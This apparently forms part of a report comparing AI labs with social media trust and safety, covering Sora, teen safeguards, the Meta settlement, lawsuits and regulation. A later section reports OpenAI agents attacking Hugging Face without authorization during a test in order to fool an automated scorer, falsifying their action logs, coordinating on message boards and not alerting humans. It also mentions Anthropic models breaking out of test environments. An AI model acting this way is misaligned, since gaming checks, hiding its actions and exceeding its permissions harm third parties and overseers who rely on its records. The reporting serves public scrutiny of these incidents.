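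Pulse showed users a daily set of cards that came to an end, unlike an Instagram feed, and it does not seem to have held people's attention in the same way. The blogger Reece (2026) was sorry to see OpenAI retire it in July 2026, but he had gone from reading it every day to skimming it every couple of days. He is only one user, but the product's short life is evidence against treating every feed like Facebook.

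Newton extended the comparison on 6 October 2025, when OpenAI let outside companies such as Zillow, Canva and Coursera run apps inside ChatGPT. In Platformer's *OpenAI’s platform play*, he recalled that Facebook had opened its "social graph" to developers in 2007, letting them build on information about users' interests and friendships. Facebook's permissive rules eventually let a quiz app pass on data about 87 million people, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used it. Newton thought people had exaggerated the firm's power to sway voters but had been right to worry about privacy.

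Newton also said that ChatGPT, unlike Facebook, has no list of friends to give away. OpenAI promised to send developers only the data they needed, though its executives were vague about how. But Newton thought a leak could do more damage, because ChatGPT stores many people's most private conversations. He predicted that one privacy disaster could end OpenAI's platform, as he said one had ended Facebook's.

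His own chronology complicates that last point. Facebook had imposed much stricter rules on developers by 2015, but it could not recall data that had already left the platform, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in 2018. This suggests that the rules OpenAI sets at launch matter most, because tightening them later would not retrieve conversations that developers had already obtained.

Newton also worried that OpenAI would sell prominent placement to apps, so that ChatGPT recommended whoever paid. Altman told him that if OpenAI took payment for something it shouldn't, instead of showing users what it thought was best, it would destroy their trust "very fast". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said there was "a lot of nuance". Newton replied that putting users first is easy before the revenue comes in.

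### Sora's changing rules

OpenAI took on the work of a social network directly with Sora, an app launched on 30 September 2025 with a scrolling feed of short AI-generated videos. Within days users had filled it with copyrighted characters and fake footage of real people, including Altman shoplifting. On 3 October Altman announced that rights holders would get more control. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that, about a week after the launch, the app was refusing to generate even characters in the public domain, such as Winnie the Pooh.

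For nearly three weeks, people spread fake videos on Sora of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a shop and acting out racist stereotypes. OpenAI blocked them after his estate complained, but maintained that there were "strong free speech interests" at stake, according to WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, described the block as a pause that followed objections from King's daughter Bernice.

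In the subheading of his Platformer column *OpenAI’s chaotic Sora policies are a sign of the times*, Newton wrote that chaos had replaced principle in content moderation. In a post about the column, Newton (2025) accused OpenAI of "flailing over content policy" and of "rushing out a product at the expense of its own reputation". He thought this was concerning as AI tools became more powerful.

OpenAI did have written rules. Its published philosophy for the Sora feed describes "walking a careful line" between protecting users and leaving room for creativity, and lists material the company may remove, including hateful content, bullying and graphic violence. At launch, parents could also choose a non-personalized feed for a teenager or block direct messages, as OpenAI explained in *Introducing parental controls* (2025). But Creative Bloq pointed out that the company had promised to launch responsibly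 and then acted on the King videos only when the estate asked. Varun Shetty, OpenAI's head of media partnerships, said the company had not restricted copyrighted material more tightly because competitors allowed it and OpenAI did not want to be at a disadvantage. His explanation supports Newton's view that OpenAI was not basing its rules on principle.

His contrast with an earlier, principled era is less convincing, because Facebook's rules were changing often when he reported on its moderators in 2019. Platforms routinely revised their rules even when they took moderation seriously. Sora stands out because OpenAI should have foreseen these problems. Fake videos of real people and copyright disputes were familiar from older platforms.

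OpenAI later closed Sora. An article in Tech Policy Press attributed the closure to falling use and the cost of generating videos, an estimated $15 million a day.

### Regulating design while protecting speech

In March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found against Meta and YouTube, and another in New Mexico found against Meta, in cases about harm to young people. Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects online companies from liability for most of what their users post. The plaintiffs avoided this protection by blaming the products' design, including endless feeds, autoplay, notifications and the "streaks" that reward daily use.

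Some defenders of the open internet think this distinction is false. Mike Masnick, who writes the blog Techdirt, asked readers to imagine an Instagram on which every video showed paint drying. He argued that nobody would be addicted to it, even with the same endless scroll and notifications, so the harm must come from the content. The law professor Eric Goldman argued that a platform's layout is itself an editorial decision about how to present other people's speech.

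Newton answered in Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* by reversing the experiment. He imagined an app that kept the harmful posts about eating disorders and self-harm but made users tap a button to see each one, didn't autoplay videos and sent no notifications. It seemed obvious to him that fewer people would be harmed. He concluded that harm at scale needs both content and design, and that since the Constitution prevents the government from regulating the content, "you can only regulate the design".

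The two thought experiments are compatible because each removes one of two joint causes of the harm. Masnick's therefore does not show that design is harmless, and Newton's shows that changing the design could help, though he did not give a measure of how much.

The legal objection is harder to answer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the First Amendment also protects platforms' choices about how to deliver speech, and it expected the appeal courts to reconsider the verdicts on that ground. The US Supreme Court has given little guidance on Section 230. In 2023 it heard a case on recommendations of terrorist propaganda but avoided ruling on the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates*.

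Newton's best examples avoid much of this difficulty. A ban on sending teenagers notifications after midnight applies regardless of their content. He admitted that recommendation algorithms are a harder case, since changing one can change both the content and the design. He opposed limits on which legal content platforms may recommend, and was alarmed that New Mexico had treated encrypted messaging as a danger to children.

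Newton was writing about social media, and this report extends his argument to chatbots. Limits on notifications or hours of use would work for ChatGPT much as they do for Instagram. Sycophancy is harder to regulate because it consists of what the chatbot says, so a rule against it would come close to regulating content. But Section 230 was written for users' posts, and ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model, so OpenAI may have a weaker claim to the law's protection.

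### The Meta settlement and optional safeguards

On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and US territories over harm to children. Newton (2026) opened *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* with testimony that George Volichenko had given two days earlier. Volichenko, a data scientist, had worked on Instagram's teen well-being team in 2022 and 2023. Instagram had introduced an optional prompt to take a ten-minute break after long scrolling, and 0.165 percent of teenagers turned it on. Volichenko testified that when he raised the low uptake of safety tools, his manager told him not to worry, "because the team exists partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits".

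That is one employee's account of what one manager said, but Newton called it "the median experience" of trust and safety work at Meta and referred to the company's "Potemkin well-being teams". The account fits the fear he expressed after TrustCon a year earlier, that trust and safety would come to resemble human resources.

The settlement turns several optional protections into defaults. Break prompts will appear every 15 minutes. Teenagers get a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, most features are unavailable to them between midnight and 6 a.m., and the apps hide like counts. According to evidence from the states, Meta once estimated that hiding likes would cost it 1 percent of its advertising revenue, then decided against making it the default. The time limit lasts only five years unless YouTube and TikTok adopt it too, and Meta pays the full sum only if they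 and Snap also settle and change their products. Newton thought Congress should set such rules, rather than "the social media cartel".

Newton did not apply this lesson to chatbots in his account of the settlement, so the inference is this report's own. Many of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers have also depended on someone choosing them. A parent has to create an account and link it, and the teenager has to leave the link in place. The break prompt's 0.165 percent figure shows that a company can announce a safety feature that reaches almost nobody. It does not predict how many families will link accounts, because a worried parent has more reason to turn on a safeguard than a teenager has to interrupt their own scrolling. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, listed the number of linked accounts among the things outsiders still did not know about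 ChatGPT.

OpenAI made some protections the default on 18 August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, reported that users whom OpenAI identifies as 13 to 17 now automatically get tighter limits on material about self-harm, violence and eating disorders. The tool that blocks ChatGPT at certain hours remains optional, whereas Meta's settlement made time limits, which reduce engagement most directly, the default. Elgan saw the launch as an admission that OpenAI could also switch off harmful features for adults but chose not to.

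A safety feature that is on by default also has to work. For the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which the Youth AI Safety Institute updated in October 2026, testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, as OpenAI had promised. But when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, no alert reached the parent. It is unclear from the test whether the software missed the conversations or OpenAI's reviewers decided against an alert. The parent had already opted in on these accounts, so higher uptake alone would not have fixed the problem.

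## AI agents and warnings from inside the labs, August to December 2026

### The attack on Hugging Face

*The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026), published five days after the Meta settlement, covers a harm with no close precedent in social media. During an internal test of hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) worked together to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data online. Nobody at OpenAI had authorized the attack.

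OpenAI investigated the incident and announced changes to its testing and monitoring. It also let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the incident for six days. The researchers published a 91-page report. Newton gave the company some credit for this, writing that because the United States regulates AI companies so lightly, OpenAI "was not required to make this level of detail public".

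The investigation also showed that Newton had been wrong about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. He had believed they were trying to steal the answers to their test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, explained that the agents could already work out any answer. But they expected an automated scorer to check whether they had reached the answers in the intended way, which it never did, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool it.

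The correction changes what OpenAI needs to fix. A company can deal with agents that steal answers by restricting access to the answers. That would not stop agents from trying to fool the scorer, which people rely on to find out what the agents did. Newton blamed his mistake on the information he had at the time and did not accuse OpenAI of misleading him. The episode shows that early accounts of an incident can get a central fact wrong, but not that OpenAI's account was dishonest. In this case, people outside the company helped correct the error.

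METR and Redwood had far better access than Facebook gave Newton on his visit to Phoenix, because they could read records of what the agents had done. In both cases, though, the company decided whether to invite anyone and how long they could stay.

The outside researchers also relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help analyse thousands of pages of transcripts. They noticed no specific lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one.

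Cotra thought the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, one that would begin with agents gaining control of the AI company. No agreed scale exists for such a judgment. Her more specific evidence is that agents repeatedly tried to replace the logs of their actions with false ones, mostly without success, and that the researchers found only three to six examples of an agent considering whether to alert a human, none of which led to an alert. In his subheading, Newton wrote that the AI industry was "begging for a slowdown" and suggested that people might listen.

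### Why Newton takes the labs' warnings seriously

The people asking for a slowdown also sell AI. In the subheading of *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (Newton, 2026), Newton called frontier labs "lousy messengers on AI safety" but thought it would be foolish to ignore them. Two days later, in *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026), he wrote that people could reasonably accuse the labs of marketing, shifting blame and regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit themselves. He could see why most people had dismissed existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it.

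Scott Alexander, whose blog Slate Star Codex had discussed "The Trauma Floor", rejected these suspicions outright in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He pointed out that experts with no stake in the labs are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 10 percent or higher. He also showed that some lab leaders held these fears before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was discussing the danger of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

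This is good evidence that the leaders are sincere. It is weaker evidence against regulatory capture, because a company can honestly fear AI and still prefer rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The survey also reports what researchers expect, and they may all be wrong.

A senior employee's admission that the company has no solution to a serious problem deserves more weight than a lab's claim that its safeguards work. The admission could frighten investors and invite regulation, whereas a lab defending its safeguards has the same interest in being believed that Facebook had when it defended its moderation sites. Even so, an outsider would want to see the evidence behind the admission.

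The labs' warnings also complicate Newton's older complaint that social networks were slow to admit harm. Several lab leaders described catastrophic risks years before their products could cause them, but kept building. Thompson (2026) asked in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* why people would build something they think could destroy the world. Acknowledging a danger early is better than denying it, but doesn't prevent a company from increasing it.

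### Coxon, Hubinger and the silence in trust and safety

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In a post with 159 million views, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Alexander thought Coxon had probably given up millions of dollars in shares.

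Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Newton noted that Hubinger had been issuing such warnings for years. But Anthropic was now worth $965 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public, and its models had broken out of test environments and compromised at least three organisations.

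According to the subheading of Newton's Platformer column from TrustCon a year earlier, the trust and safety industry was responding to its own decline with silence. The contrast with Coxon and Hubinger is an inference from his reporting. It is clearest with Hubinger, because he criticized his company's readiness while still working there. Newton had waited for a trust and safety leader to do the same, and none had. Coxon is a less exact match because he helped build the models, so his nearest equivalent at Facebook would be an engineer who worked on the news feed.

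Several things probably explain the difference. Trust and safety workers had told Newton they feared nobody else would hire them, whereas experienced AI researchers have plenty of choices. Hubinger was also saying something his employer largely accepts. Newton wrote that a sense of doom attracts people to Anthropic, gives them a purpose and sometimes drives them away. Meta never recruited moderators by warning them that Facebook could cause a catastrophe, so a moderator who described its dangers was contradicting the company.

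By speaking out, neither man gained control over what Anthropic does, but their warnings reached politicians. Thompson reported that dozens of them, in the United States and abroad, called for new AI safety rules after Coxon resigned.

### What the labs share with the platforms

Commercial pressure on safety staff is the most direct similarity between labs and social platforms. Alexander cites a New Yorker account of OpenAI in 2017, when Amodei worked there. Amodei feared that companies would neglect safety in a race to build powerful AI, and he hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that the labs form a coalition to avoid one. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Alexander writes that Amodei led a faction that put safety first and that Brockman's faction usually prevailed.

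Trust and safety workers had told Newton that they did not have the final say either. Unlike them, Amodei could leave and help found a competitor. Yet Coxon accused that competitor of racing too, which suggests that the pressure to race comes from the market as well as from whoever runs a company.

Both industries also depend heavily on voluntary rules and disclosure. Meta's research on teenagers became public only because Frances Haugen leaked it, whereas the details of the Hugging Face attack came out because OpenAI agreed to their release. Anthropic likewise hired METR to investigate its own models' break-ins. These arrangements are better than a leak, but a company under more pressure could stop making them.

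### Where misalignment differs from moderation

Moderators handle other people's posts, and companies can restore posts they remove by mistake. But a misaligned agent takes actions itself, and some of them, such as breaking into another company's systems, can't be undone by deleting anything.

The difference in reversibility is one of degree, because moderation failures can also have permanent consequences. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) recalls that Meta admitted people had used its platform to incite violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Removing those posts later could not reverse the violence. Most moderation decisions, though, are much smaller and easier to correct.

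Concealment is a larger difference. Trust and safety teams are used to people who hide things, such as users who misspell slurs to get past filters, but a Facebook auditor could still open the post and look at it. Someone investigating an AI agent may have to rely on logs that the agent has falsified.

The Hugging Face attack also happened during an internal test, before any customer was involved. Many trust and safety tools, including user reports, appeals, age limits and parental controls, work only once people are using a product, so none of them would have protected Hugging Face.

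*Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, explains that social networks often caught bad actors by their behaviour instead of their words. For example, a program looking for misinformation might ignore what a post said and measure how quickly groups of accounts reshared it. The essay argues that this method is largely unavailable for chatbots, because most conversations involve one user and one AI. It may become useful again with agents that work in groups. The agents in the Hugging Face attack set up message boards to communicate, and platforms have learned to look for patterns such as sudden bursts of coordination. Looking for such patterns would help only if the company kept records that the agents could not alter.

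### How people from trust and safety make the comparison

Many others have compared AI with social media, and those who worked on platform safety tend to draw more practical lessons than Newton does. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) drew on her experience at TikTok and elsewhere. She argued that companies should build safety in from the start, employ specialists such as child development experts, publish their failures, prepare for unforeseen harms, and involve the people most likely to suffer. She noted that social media sites had carried Islamic State material for years before the companies set up a joint forum, which gave them their first formal way to share information about terrorist content.

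She also recognized that the comparison is weaker in some ways, since social networks amplified what users made, whereas advanced AI systems "actively generate, decide and act". Responsibility is also harder to assign with AI, because one company may develop a model and another may build the product that uses it.

Her claim that hiding problems to avoid liability "inevitably backfires" is too strong. Meta's response to the Haugen leak suggests that a company can avoid leaks of damaging research by not doing the research.

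Carozza and Nossel, who sit on Meta's Oversight Board, called the labs' content policies "paper-thin". They compared Meta's roughly 80 pages of public rules for its social networks with just over three for its AI, and put OpenAI's guidelines at just over 1,000 words. They want users to be able to object to false or harmful answers and to reach a human in serious cases. But length is a poor measure of a policy, and Newton's reporting from Phoenix shows how badly a company can enforce a very long one. OpenAI also publishes a much longer document, its Model Spec, on how its models should behave.

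Carozza and Nossel's legal point is more persuasive. They expect the labs to have less protection from lawsuits than the platforms did, because a chatbot's answers come from the company's own product. They also noted that OpenAI's advisory council on mental health had one British member and otherwise only North Americans, although people use the company's products in more than 150 countries. They praised Meta for submitting to outside oversight, but as board members they have an obvious interest in that view.

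David Sullivan, who runs an industry partnership on trust and safety, discussed how AI labs organise this work in a podcast conversation, *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025). He said that labs have separate groups for catastrophic risks, bias and accountability, and trust and safety, and that these groups do not talk to each other enough. Ravi Iyer, who had worked on moderation at Meta, said the "original sin" of social media was believing that more use always means more value. He warned that a chatbot company with the same belief would make its product more flattering.

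Iyer also thought that companies should ask users whether they had been harmed, instead of counting posts that broke a rule. The comment "nice sweater" breaks no rule, but it can be bullying. Asking users would be a useful check on OpenAI's figures for bad responses, but it wouldn't help assess an agent's behaviour in a test, where there is no user to ask.

Sullivan went further and called the focus on models "a distraction" from the products people use. That is reasonable for companion chatbots, but the attack on Hugging Face is a strong counterexample, because the danger came from what the models did before they were part of any product.

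*Speed-Running Content Moderation* comes closer to the problem of misalignment. It recommends putting most of the effort into training a model to make good choices, and using filters on its answers as a last resort. The essay promotes its author's current employer, Forum AI, which evaluates models' answers, but the advice makes sense for chatbots. For much more capable systems, the advice depends on developers being able to tell whether the training has worked, which is part of the problem that Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan to solve.

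### Newton's arguments and his critics

Newton's own columns on the agents and the labs' warnings draw mainly on what the agents did, what METR found and what people inside the labs were saying, rather than on comparisons with social media. This fits the subject, because Facebook's history offers little guidance on whether an AI system will deceive the people testing it.

Newton still draws the comparison, but in 2026 he used it more for law and politics. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*, about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, opened with *Murthy v. Missouri*, a Supreme Court case about whether the Biden administration had unlawfully pressed social networks to remove posts. In October, when eight states sued OpenAI, Platformer asked in a column's subheading whether "the approach that beat Meta in New Mexico" would work against ChatGPT.

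Some people have thought that Newton and his Hard Fork co-host, Kevin Roose, overstate AI's importance. Early in the show's run, Roose published a long conversation with an erratic version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which drew attention and ridicule. Newton wrote in September 2026 that the ridicule previewed how commentators would twist themselves "into pretzels" to deny that anything important was happening.

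That answers people who think AI is trivial, but not those who think it is important and worry that Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, is too close to the industry. Two admissions in his columns are more helpful on that point. He told readers that he had been wrong about the agents' motive, and he said Coxon's post had made little impression on him at first because of "the bubble I inhabit."

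### Lawsuits, regulators and pending bills

The states are suing OpenAI with a legal method developed against social media companies. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which the site Newsroom America credits to Platformer, explains that New Mexico had accused Meta of telling the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew they weren't. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. The suits against OpenAI also rely on consumer-protection law, so they may depend on whether the company told the truth about ChatGPT.

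Others saw the same pattern. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found that many of the accusations resembled those Meta had just settled. In *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, Zweifel-Keegan saw that state attorneys general were newly willing to act quickly against AI developers. But only eight states joined this action, compared with 42 attorneys general in the 2023 litigation against Meta. OpenAI is also likely to argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that the people who came to harm were already in crisis.

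Besides penalties and safer chatbots, the states have asked courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Florida, which had sued separately in June, sought an emergency order to halt model development, according to Walker and Lotz's *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (2026). Consumer-protection law is an awkward tool for this because it mainly concerns what companies tell customers. It could also make a lab more cautious about publishing its failures, as liability seems to have done at Meta.

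By December 2026 other forms of outside accountability were developing. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The European Commission gained the power on 2 August to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed banning superintelligence and temporarily pausing advanced AI development. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three other proposals, each of which would create a federal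 regulator and let the government block dangerous models. None of these proposals had become law, so an American lab could still largely decide for itself whether the public saw an account as detailed as the one from METR and Redwood.
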